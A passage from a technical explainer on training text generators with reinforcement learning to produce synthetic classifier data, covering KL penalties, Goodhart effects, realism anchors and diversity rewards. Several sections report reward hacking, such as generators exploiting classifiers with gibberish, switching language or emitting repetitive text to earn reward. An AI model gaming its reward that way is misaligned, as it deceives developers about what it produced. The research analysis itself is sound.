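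$$J(\pi)=\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\rho(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\pi(x)}.$$

The numerator does not sum to one over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_x\rho(x)e^{R(x)/\beta}$, turns it into a probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every generator, and the second is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

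Suppose the reference model writes in a certain style 1% of the time, and that texts in this style have a reward of 1 and all others 0. At $\beta=0.5$ the style's weight is $0.01\times e^{2}=0.074$, compared with 0.99 for everything else, which gives it 7% of the output. Smaller values of $\beta$ change the picture quickly:

| $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ | Share of outputs in the style | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
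|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The penalty works well against gibberish. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). At $\beta=0.1$, a nonsense string with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ and a reward of 1 would still have a probability of only about $10^{-28}$. The penalty is much weaker against fluent text that exploits the classifier, because the reference model already writes some of it.

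In *Generative Conversational Networks*, $\beta$ started at 0.2, and the reward was 0.5 higher for an example the classifier got right than for one it got wrong. At the optimum, these values multiply the odds of generating a correctly classified example rather than a misclassified one by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

With a dataset-level reward, the formula applies to whole datasets, and the divergences of independent sentences add up, so a batch of 200 sentences has 200 times the penalty of one. At $\beta=0.2$, a dataset that scores 0.05 higher becomes only $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ times as probable relative to the others. Developers who use one reward per dataset therefore need a far smaller $\beta$.

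### Adjusting β during training

The same $\beta$ can lead to different results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Its solution was to choose a target divergence and let $\beta$ follow it:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

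$\beta$ rises when the generator has drifted too far and falls when it has stayed too close. Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. A loop with 15 retraining rounds and one adjustment per round could raise it by at most 35%. *Pixelis* (2026), a system for visual reasoning, targets 0.15 nats per token and also adjusts $\beta$ based on the accumulated error and its rate of change, which helps $\beta$ settle faster.

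Some developers also use the divergence as a warning sign. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because in their experience the model in such runs had learned to earn reward with repetitive text.

Another option is to replace the reference model with the current generator after each training period, as *Generative Conversational Networks* probably did. After $i$ periods, the theoretical optimum is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of $\beta/i$. In practice, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference model worked better than lowering $\beta$ on that schedule, and attributes this to the generator staying near the good region it had already found. The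 drawback for synthetic data is that the reference model moves with the generator, and nothing keeps either of them close to realistic text.

Developers can also train without the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that using it differs little from stopping the run at a chosen divergence. The penalty gave higher measured reward at the same divergence, but not higher true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two large reasoning projects from 2025 that trained successfully without the penalty. At least one used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a score on 20 sentences.

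### Large false rewards at a small divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a generator can earn an enormous false reward even when the divergence is small. The paper splits the measured reward $U$ into the true value $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U=V+X$. The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a reward above $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-at}$, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

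Suppose the reference model's output exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail. A new generator writes such texts with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, at a divergence of roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\log\frac{10/t}{t^{-3}}.$$

For $t=1{,}000$, 1% of the output changes and the divergence is 0.15 nats. For $t=1{,}000{,}000$, one text in 100,000 changes and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The generator gets the same gain with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme texts. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same changes produce a divergence of about 10 nats in both cases.

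This argument carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed, a generator with a tiny divergence can barely improve it, so nearly all the gain in reward must be error. The theorem proves that such generators exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together in an ordinary run. They think the danger is greater when developers cap the divergence or adjust $\beta$ to reach a target divergence, because the generator can then raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme while the quality of its other output declines.

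They also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if value and error are independent and light-tailed and the value has no upper limit. Their counterexample shows that independence is essential. In it, the true value $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it has a mean of zero and a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and unbiased, but the highest rewards come almost entirely from mediocre texts with large positive errors, so the average true value of the highest-reward texts tends to zero.

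Current reward models do not seem to meet the heavy-tail condition. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two of them and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of the output would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.026.

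Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption. They modelled optimisation as selecting texts whose measured reward exceeds a threshold $m$. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the selected texts have an average true value of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

When the true value has variance $a=4$, the error has variance $b=1$ and their covariance $c$ is zero, each additional point of measured reward brings 0.8 points of real gain. With $c=1$, it brings 0.71. Continued gains are guaranteed only if the true value varies more than the error. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each additional point of measured reward lowers the true value by 0.25, so selection makes the texts worse. In one heavy-tailed case, where the error tends to be large when the true value is small, the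 true value falls to its minimum.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proposed a different penalty. Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x \pi(x)^{\alpha}\rho(x)^{1-\alpha},$$

which grows steeply if any text becomes many times more probable than before. In the example with the tail $t^{-3}$, the order-2 divergence rises from about 11.5 to 18.4 as $t$ goes from a thousand to a million, while the KL divergence almost vanishes. (The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove covers somewhat lighter tails than this one.) To test the idea, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed on purpose by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the verdict of a stronger reward model first improved and then collapsed. With Rényi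 penalties it improved and levelled off.

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it has no heavy tail, and the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart does not apply to it. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average accuracy to $\sqrt{k/2}$ for a KL divergence of $k$ nats, which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. But if the reward is computed on a whole dataset of 200 sentences, 0.02 nats per sentence adds up to 4 nats, and the limit rises to about 1.4, which exceeds the reward's whole range.

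Influence and metagradient rewards are less safe because they have no fixed upper bound. GRPO reduces the effect of outliers by standardising rewards within each group, so no standardised reward in a group of four can exceed 1.73. GRPO evidently isn't enough on its own, because Zhang and colleagues also trained with it.

### Anchoring the text to real examples

A KL penalty, even one that works perfectly, only keeps the generator close to the reference model, which may write quite differently from real users. A traveller might type "need to cancel tmrw 9am", while a language model tends to write "I would like to cancel my booking for tomorrow." Suppose the terse style makes up 1% of the reference model's output and 60% of real requests. Raising its share to 60% then produces a KL divergence of 2.1 nats, the same as raising an equally rare style that merely exploits the classifier by that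 amount. Fine-tuning the reference model on the seed data narrows the gap, but having only 30 sentences limits the improvement.

Mixing seed data into the classifier's training set limits the damage from a bad batch but does not constrain what the generator writes. In the travel example, the 30 real sentences make up 13% of the training set. Counting each one 6.7 times would raise their share to half, but the classifier might then memorise them. Mixing can even encourage odd text, because the classifier already learns ordinary requests from the seed sentences. The generator therefore gets more reward for supplying whatever the seed data lacks, even if the result doesn't resemble a request.

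A likelihood term acts on the generator directly. The developers add the average log-probability of the $m$ seed sentences to the objective,

$$J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(x_j),$$

so that ordinary language-model training continues alongside reinforcement learning, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. This discourages the generator from forgetting real sentences but hardly from adding unrealistic ones. If a tenth of its output turns into one gibberish string and the rest keeps its proportions, the log-probability of each real sentence falls by only 0.105. A KL penalty would count about 6.6 nats if the string's reference probability were $10^{-30}$. And with so few seed sentences, the term is highest for a generator that recites them.

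The developers could also have the generator rewrite real examples. A paraphrase usually keeps the subject and label of the original, so a cancellation remains a cancellation. However, there are only so many ways to reword 30 sentences, and the generator may not follow the instruction. Thrush and colleagues' generator was also told to rephrase articles, yet it switched to German or to a meaningless identifier when that increased its reward. Limiting the number of changed words would enforce the instruction, but the generator could satisfy that limit by copying the source. Paraphrases that look faithful can also have hidden effects, such as the QR code in GPT-2's weights.

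A discriminator or a language-model judge can score how natural each sentence sounds. A discriminator trained on only 30 real sentences can memorise them and classify everything else as generated. A language-model judge needs no real examples, but its scores reflect general standards of good writing, so it would probably give a low score to a realistic message such as "need to cancel tmrw 9am".

### Real documents that vote for synthetic ones

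The reward can instead measure resemblance to real examples. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, did this for private documents that the developers are not allowed to read. The method relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published numbers reveal very little about any single document. In an earlier method, Aug-PE, an unchanged language model writes candidates, each private document votes for the candidate most similar to it, and the popular candidates guide the next round. DP-RFT uses the votes as a reward for training the generator with PPO. It also makes them graded, so that each of the $N$ private documents $r_i$ gives every candidate $d$ a vote equal to their similarity:

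$$R_{\text{sim}}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(d,r_i).$$

An embedding model computes the similarities, and the algorithm caps them and adds random noise to protect privacy. The reward is a surrogate because computing it does not require retraining a task model.

Rewarding similarity alone led to reward hacking, so a candidate gets no reward if GPT-4o rates it below 6 out of 10 or, on two of the datasets, if its length is too far from the requested one. Xu and colleagues describe the rating as adherence to the prompt, but their instructions to GPT-4o also mention helpfulness, depth and creativity, so it is closer to a rating of general quality. They had first tried a larger KL penalty, but it did not stop the hacking, and it discouraged the generator from moving closer to the private documents.

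The generator was a Qwen model with three billion parameters. To evaluate the data, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 2,000 generated documents (700 for meetings) and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in unseen real ones. Without privacy noise, the percentages were:

| Training data | Medical abstracts | BBC news | Chatbot conversations | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
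| Untrained generator | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| Aug-PE | 33.9 | 31.0 | 42.4 | 32.6 |
| DP-RFT | 38.3 | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.0 |
| Real documents | 40.3 | 39.1 | 51.0 | 47.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped a lot on conversations but hardly at all on news. The strictest privacy setting lowered DP-RFT's score by at most 1.6 points. At that setting, Aug-PE scored higher than DP-RFT on meetings (34.0 to 33.4), although the paper claims that DP-RFT leads throughout. The evaluation measured next-token prediction on real documents, which is close to testing how much the generated text resembles them, so the results do not show whether such text would improve a classifier.

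Averaging the votes can give rare kinds of document too little influence. If the similarity is the cosine between embeddings, a candidate's average similarity to all documents depends on those documents only through their average embedding, so the highest-scoring candidate sits in the middle of the collection. The results on medical abstracts fit this explanation. When Xu and colleagues removed the quality check, the generated abstracts had an average similarity of 0.56 to the private collection, higher than the 0.54 of real abstracts, but GPT-2's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 36.9%.

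In the travel example, a reward for resembling real data would therefore favour another "I want to cancel my booking" over rarer phrasings that would improve the classifier more.

### Measuring closeness

Developers measure the generator's distance from the reference model by sampling texts from the generator and averaging $\log\pi(x)-\log\rho(x)$. This KL estimate uses no real data, so it does not measure how close the generator is to real text. The perplexity of held-out real text under the generator gives some information about this, since it rises if the generator stops covering some kinds of real text. However, perplexity can stay low while part of the output is nonsense, for the same reason that a likelihood term hardly discourages nonsense.

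Embedding distances compare the generator's output with real text. The Fréchet distance, which Xu and colleagues report, compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings. Before training, their generator had its lowest perplexity, 4.0, on the chatbot conversations, compared with 6.8 on the medical abstracts. But its output was further from the real text for conversations, with a Fréchet distance of 1.06, than for abstracts, with a distance of 0.50. The generator predicted real conversations well but did not produce similar ones when prompted.

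The most direct test of how close generated text is to real text is to train a classifier to tell them apart and measure its accuracy on texts it did not train on. On an equal mixture, an accuracy of 50% means that the classifier did no better than chance. The best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. An accuracy of 75% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.5. But the classifier may have learned only that real travellers omit full stops, which has no bearing on their intent. The measured accuracy is also imprecise when the test set is small. With 20 real and 20 generated sentences, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

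### Whether the text has to be realistic

Several results suggest that realism is unnecessary. *Generative Teaching Networks* trained accurate classifiers on unrecognisable images. In the toy problem of Ruiz and colleagues, using a simulator that could not reproduce the real clusters did no harm. In the DP-RFT experiments without privacy noise, Aug-PE's output was closer to the real documents by Fréchet distance on all four datasets, but GPT-2 learned more from DP-RFT's output.

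However, real documents were the best training data for GPT-2 on all of those datasets, outperforming DP-RFT by 2 to 14 points. This supports using real data more than it supports making generated text realistic, because real documents differ from generated ones in content and variety as well as style. There is little direct evidence on whether realism helps text classifiers. Testing this would require comparing realistic and unrealistic sentences that are equally varied and correctly labelled.

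The better argument for realism is that the reward score covers one kind of task model and one reward set, and an unreadable sentence may be useful only for that combination. People can check the label of a readable sentence and judge whether a customer might send it. With 20 reward sentences, the travel company should probably accept a somewhat lower score to make these checks possible. If it had several thousand, it could use a smaller $\beta$ and test the resulting data on a classifier with a different architecture.

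## Keeping generated text diverse

Text can pass all of these checks and still be repetitive. If all 40 cancellation sentences in a batch are versions of "I want to cancel my booking", each is realistic and correctly labelled, but the travel classifier learns little more from all 40 than it would from one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a generator repetitive, and in the extreme case, called mode collapse, it produces only a few kinds of output. How repetitive the generator becomes depends largely on whether an example's reward falls as similar examples become more common.

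### Why policy gradients narrow the output

Suppose a generator writes texts of kind A with probability $q$ and texts of kind B with probability $1-q$, where a single logit $\theta$ sets $q$, as in the earlier generator with one weight. If every text of kind A has the reward $r_A$ and every text of kind B the reward $r_B$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[q\,r_A+(1-q)\,r_B\big]=q(1-q)(r_A-r_B).$$

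If A's reward is even slightly higher, this gradient is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps making B less likely, though more slowly as B becomes rare.

Noise can eliminate one kind of text even when the rewards are equal. With a dataset-level reward, noise from retraining the classifier shifts $\theta$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is that kind's share of the generated text. A small shift in $\theta$ then changes $q$ by about $q(1-q)$ times the shift, so the same noise moves $q$ about 127 times as far at $q=0.5$ as at $q=0.99$. As a result, a generator easily drifts away from an even mix and then stays near a lopsided one for a long time.

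Rare texts are also at a disadvantage because they seldom appear in a batch. A sentence with a probability of 0.05 will almost certainly appear among 200 samples, but one with a probability of 0.001 has only an 18% chance. However useful the rare sentence is, it usually earns no reward, and it loses probability when the sampled sentences gain. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They proved that, in a simplified form of training with a KL penalty, the initially more probable of two correct answers is at least as likely as the other to gain probability.

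### Rewards that depend on the current mix

A dataset's value does not usually grow in proportion to the number of examples of one kind, since the first few teach more than later ones. Let the value of a dataset with share $q$ of kind A be

$$V(q)=\sqrt q+0.8\sqrt{1-q}.$$

A dataset of A alone is worth 1.00 and one of B alone 0.80. The best mix is where another example of either kind would add the same amount:

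$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt q}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1-q}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{1}{1.64}\approx0.61,$$

with a value of 1.28.

Now suppose a frozen scorer gives every text of kind A a reward of 1 and every text of kind B a reward of 0.8, which are accurate values for each kind on its own. The expected reward is then $0.8+0.2q$, so the policy gradient drives $q$ to 1. If the generator starts with an even mix, its average reward rises from 0.90 to 1.00 while the value of its data falls from 1.27 to 1.00.

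A marginal reward is the value that a little more of one kind would add to the current mix. The developers recompute it as the mix changes:

| Share of A | Dataset value | Marginal reward for A | Marginal reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.79 |

The generator gains by writing more A when $q$ is below 0.61 and more B when $q$ is above it, so the update stops at the best mix, $q=0.61$. If the developers computed the marginal rewards only once, at $q=0.5$, and kept using those values (0.71 for A and 0.57 for B), $q$ would go to 1 again.

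Metagradients are marginal rewards of this kind because they come from a task model trained on the current batch. A dataset-level reward also favours a share near 0.61 because it scores the whole mix, though noise in the reward can still cause drift. Surrogate rewards from a frozen model don't correct the mix in this way. Updating a learned scorer doesn't guarantee a correction either. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) cites earlier work on human feedback in which each new reward model was trained on output that had already narrowed.

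Sundaram and colleagues compared their reward for measured progress with proxies from self-play, where a model writes its own practice problems and is rewarded for properties of them such as suitable difficulty. They report that rewarding measured progress avoided the instability and loss of diversity typical of the proxies. The two-kinds example could explain this, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a reward that changes with the mix, because the rewards also differed in other ways. For example, only the reward for measured progress used real problems.

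### Why a KL penalty may not preserve variety

A KL penalty may protect variety by keeping the generator near a reference model that writes many kinds of text. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that the generator cannot collapse under this penalty, because if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum.

But a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. Under the optimum derived earlier, the ratio between two texts $x$ and $y$ is

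$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(y)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)-R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one text about 22,000 times as probable relative to the other. In the two-kinds example with the frozen scorer and an even reference mix, the optimal $q$ is 0.73 at $\beta=0.2$, 0.88 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.98 at $\beta=0.05$. The corresponding dataset values are 1.27, 1.21 and 1.10.

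When two texts have equal rewards, the exponential in the ratio is 1, so they keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model writes "I want to cancel my booking" 1,000 times as often as an equally good but unusual phrasing, the trained generator will too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this that the usual objective often has a narrow optimum, so a better optimiser would not help. They found that changing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably help either.

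*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. There is then a trade-off between breadth and the share of valid outputs, and a small $\beta$ favours validity. For example, narrowing from eight equally common kinds of output to one adds $\log 8\approx2.08$ nats of KL divergence. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is only 0.021, so losing seven of the eight kinds is worthwhile if it raises validity by just over two percentage points.

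### Changing the reward for rare good texts

The ratio above suggests a remedy. Two good texts become equally probable if the developers raise the rarer one's reward by enough to offset its lower reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues choose an anchor $z$, a good text that the reference model considers probable, and give every other good text $x$ the reward

$$R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(x)}.$$

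If the anchor is four times as probable as $x$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bonus is 0.14. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, gives correct and incorrect texts different adjustments:

$$r_{\text{DS}}(x)=\begin{cases}r(x)-\gamma_p\log\rho(x)&\text{if }x\text{ is correct,}\\ r(x)+\gamma_n\log\rho(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

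Log-probabilities are negative, so the first line gives a bonus to unlikely correct texts and the second gives a penalty to unlikely incorrect ones. Under a KL penalty, the optimal probabilities of correct texts with the same original reward are proportional to $\rho(x)^{1-\gamma_p/\beta}$. If $\gamma_p=\beta$, these texts are all equally probable, as in the method of GX-Chen and colleagues. In practice, Gai and colleagues add these terms to GRPO's advantages and use the log-probabilities of the generator that wrote the samples instead of those of the reference model.

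The differential smoothing paper measures variety by pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. In one comparison, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 by 9.5 points over the untrained model but lowered pass@8,192 by 3.8 points, so it had made some correct solutions very rare. Differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 12.7 points and pass@8,192 by 1.6. A theorem in the paper is meant to show that the method beats a general entropy bonus in both correctness and diversity, but the printed inequality for diversity is reversed, presumably by mistake.

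Giving every correct solution the same probability suits a mathematics problem better than a training set. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable sentences for cancelling a booking and ten for asking about baggage. A generator that picks evenly among the 1,010 sentences would ask about baggage about 1% of the time. Developers usually want a balance between kinds of example, and a bonus for individual sentences does not achieve that.

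### Variety of wording and coverage of cases

Training data for the travel classifier can vary in its wording or in the intents it covers. A dataset of four cancellations varies only the wording: "please cancel my trip", "I no longer need that flight", "call off tomorrow's reservation" and "we are not travelling after all". Another dataset covers four intents with one template: "I want to book a flight", and the same sentence with "change", "cancel" and "refund" in place of "book". A classifier needs both kinds of variety, but most common measures of diversity respond mainly to wording.

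Distinct-$n$ divides the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. The cancellations score 1.00 for both single words and word pairs, while the template scores 0.38 and 0.55 respectively. The cancellations therefore rate as far more diverse, although they cover only one of the five intents. The score also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common words recur, so comparisons require samples of equal size.

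Self-BLEU also depends on shared word sequences, so it would favour the four cancellations too. It can fail to detect when a generator repeats one idea in many wordings, and it would penalise formulaic requests that differ only in the word that determines the intent.

Embedding spread is usually the average distance between pairs of texts,

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big),$$

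where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$. It can recognise paraphrases that share no words. But 50 copies of one sentence and 50 copies of another, at a distance of 1 from each other, have an average distance of 0.51, even though the dataset contains only two sentences. An irrelevant sentence about gardening would raise the spread as well.

Cluster share is the fraction of a batch that belongs to the same group of similar texts. It detects the two repeated sentences, since each group has a share of 0.5. The result depends on the similarity measure and the threshold for grouping texts. A loose threshold groups texts with different intents together, while a strict one puts every paraphrase in its own group.

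Entropy uses the generator's own probabilities, so computing it doesn't require comparing texts. But it treats all differences alike. If the generator adds a random six-digit booking number to each sentence, its entropy rises by $\log 10^6\approx13.8$ nats, but the classifier learns nothing new about intents.

*Rebellious Student* (2026) similarly criticizes diversity rewards for reasoning models, arguing that embedding similarity, $n$-gram overlap and outcome counts capture superficial variation. For a classifier, developers can measure coverage more directly by listing the cases it must handle and counting the examples of each. The list might include every intent, polite and terse requests, and cancellations that do not contain the word "cancel". But it omits any case the developers did not think of.

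### Entropy bonuses and controlled prompts

An entropy bonus adds $\kappa H(\pi)$ to the objective, where $H(\pi)$ is the generator's entropy. It is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution. It gives the largest bonus to the least probable texts, including misspellings and nonsense. Developers therefore tend to keep $\kappa$ small and combine the bonus with an ordinary KL penalty. *Ask to Distill* uses coefficients of 0.01 for entropy and 0.005 for the KL penalty.

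*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a stronger correction, dividing the reward by the outcome's current probability. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. In the two-kinds example, the frozen rewards of 1 and 0.8 give $q=1/1.8\approx0.56$ and a dataset value of 1.28, almost the best possible. Individual sentences have tiny probabilities, so the developers would first have to define broader outcomes.

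They can avoid much of the problem by prompting the generator separately for each class, as in the travel example. No intent can then disappear unless the generator ignores the prompt. If the text reveals its class $c$, the total entropy is

$$H(x)=H(c)+\sum_c w_c\,H(x\mid c),$$

where $w_c$ is the share of prompts for that class. Five equal classes contribute 1.61 nats even if the generator writes just one sentence for each. Equal shares are rarely ideal but often lose little. In the two-kinds example, an even mix has 99.4% of the best possible value.

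GRPO usually compares sentences generated from the same prompt. When the prompt names the class, sentences are therefore compared only within their class, and each class can still shrink to a few phrasings. Adding a different seed sentence to each prompt helps. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) applies this idea to programming problems, using real code snippets as seeds for variety and coverage. Its generator then revises each problem over several turns to change the difficulty.

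If the developers cannot specify the kind of text in the prompt but can recognise it afterwards, they can reward a target mix. *MaD-RL* (2026) compares how often each outcome occurs in the generator's samples with a known target distribution. For one of the divergences it considers, an outcome with target share $P^*$ and current share $P$ gets a reward of $\log(P^*/P)$, up to a constant. An intent with a target of 20% gets −0.69 if it makes up 40% of the output and +0.69 if it makes up 10%. The reward adjusts as the mix changes, but the developers have to know the right mix in advance.

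### A penalty for crowded clusters

*Ask to Distill*, a preprint from October 2026, starts from a frozen scorer and adds a penalty for repetition. Its generator writes questions for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher provides its own probabilities at each token. The reward estimates how much a question lets the student learn. At each token $t$ of the student's answer, the score is

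$$s_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},1\right)\omega_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the disagreement between teacher and student, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_t$ is the teacher's total probability for the student's 16 most likely tokens. The score is high where the teacher gives more probability to a different token that is already plausible under the student's distribution. The method sums the scores over an answer of length $L$, divides by $\sqrt L$, and further discounts long answers.

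To test the score, the researchers updated the same starting student once on each of 1,500 real questions, separately. The average score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the resulting improvement, but the correlation fell to 0.40 after they controlled for answer length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty. This is useful evidence about individual questions, but because every update started from the same student, the test could not detect that a second, similar question teaches less. The frozen scorer cannot detect this either.

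The diversity penalty groups the 64 questions in a batch by their word overlap and multiplies the reward of question $x_i$ by

$$P_{\text{div}}(x_i)=\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda\,\mathrm{share}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{share}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the batch in the same cluster and $\lambda=1$. A question with no close match keeps 98% of its reward, and one in a cluster of 16 keeps 75%. In the two-kinds example, with the kinds as clusters, this penalty stops the generator at $q=0.56$ and a value of 1.28. The strength matters: if $\lambda$ is 0.2 or less, $q$ still goes to 1.

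Under the published settings, the penalty's clusters merge only if their average distance, one minus BLEU similarity, is at most 0.1. Taken literally, this threshold groups near-copies but leaves most paraphrases separate. The penalty also works only before collapse is complete. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of eight questions, so if all eight belong to one cluster, their shared penalty cancels out. If all 64 belong to one cluster, every reward is zero and there is no gradient to move the generator away from that cluster.

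In the ablation, the student scored 45.0% on AIME 2024 and 35.8% on AIME 2025, two sets of 30 competition problems, with the full reward. Without the diversity penalty, accuracy fell by 4.2 and 6.0 points. On AIME 2026, the student scored 29.2% with the full reward, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy by between 2.1 and 3.4 points. Accuracy fell on all three sets, but each drop amounts to fewer than two problems, and the paper reports no spread for them. It also gives no measure of how varied the questions were with and without the penalty.

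In a separate programming experiment, recomputing the reward for a stronger student improved accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy was 40.5% after one round of question generation and distillation, and 41.0% after two more rounds, each with the updated student in the scorer. The method already penalised repetition, so this result does not show that frozen scorers are harmless without a penalty.

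### A reward for distance from earlier problems

Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, used embeddings to reward novelty across the whole training run. A single model writes mathematics problems and learns to solve them, starting from the problem "What is 1+1?". Each valid new problem joins a pool, and samples from the pool serve as prompts for later problems. The diversity reward for a problem $x$ is its distance from the nearest problem already in the pool $\mathcal P$,

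$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\min_{y\in\mathcal P}\big(1-\cos(e_x,e_y)\big).$$

Because the diversity reward uses a problem's minimum distance from the others, a copy gets zero even if it is far from everything else, whereas average spread could still reward it. The reward also falls as the model fills an area with problems. The full reward combines this distance with scores for correct formatting, longer solutions and moderate difficulty, which is measured by how often the model's attempts agree on an answer.

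Kwan and colleagues removed the diversity reward in an ablation with a three-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Version | Mathematics average | General reasoning average | Different concepts in the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.58 | 14.31 | – |
| Without diversity reward | 26.84 | 14.52 | 3,328 |
| With diversity reward | 29.57 | 17.02 | 5,914 |

The diversity reward accounts for about two thirds of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in general reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the ablation in *Ask to Distill* because coverage, measured by the concept count, changed along with accuracy. The starting problem hardly mattered, with mathematics averages of 29.72 from a geometry problem and 29.38 from a competition problem.

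*OpenSIR* also labelled the topics of 50 of its own problems and 50 from R-Zero, an earlier self-play system whose cluster penalty *Ask to Distill* adopted. R-Zero's problems covered only a few topics, while those from *OpenSIR* had spread from arithmetic and algebra to calculus, optimisation and statistics. A penalty on similar wording evidently does not ensure that a generator covers different topics, though the sample was small and the systems differed in other ways.

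The embedding reward did not sustain variety indefinitely either. In a single longer run, accuracy rose until step 300 and then levelled off. By then, the generated problems varied less in topic and difficulty than earlier ones had.

### Removing duplicates after training

Deduplication leaves the generator alone and filters its output. *Ask to Distill* generates 20,000 questions and first compares their words by Jaccard similarity,

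$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two questions. It removes near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and then questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with one it has kept.

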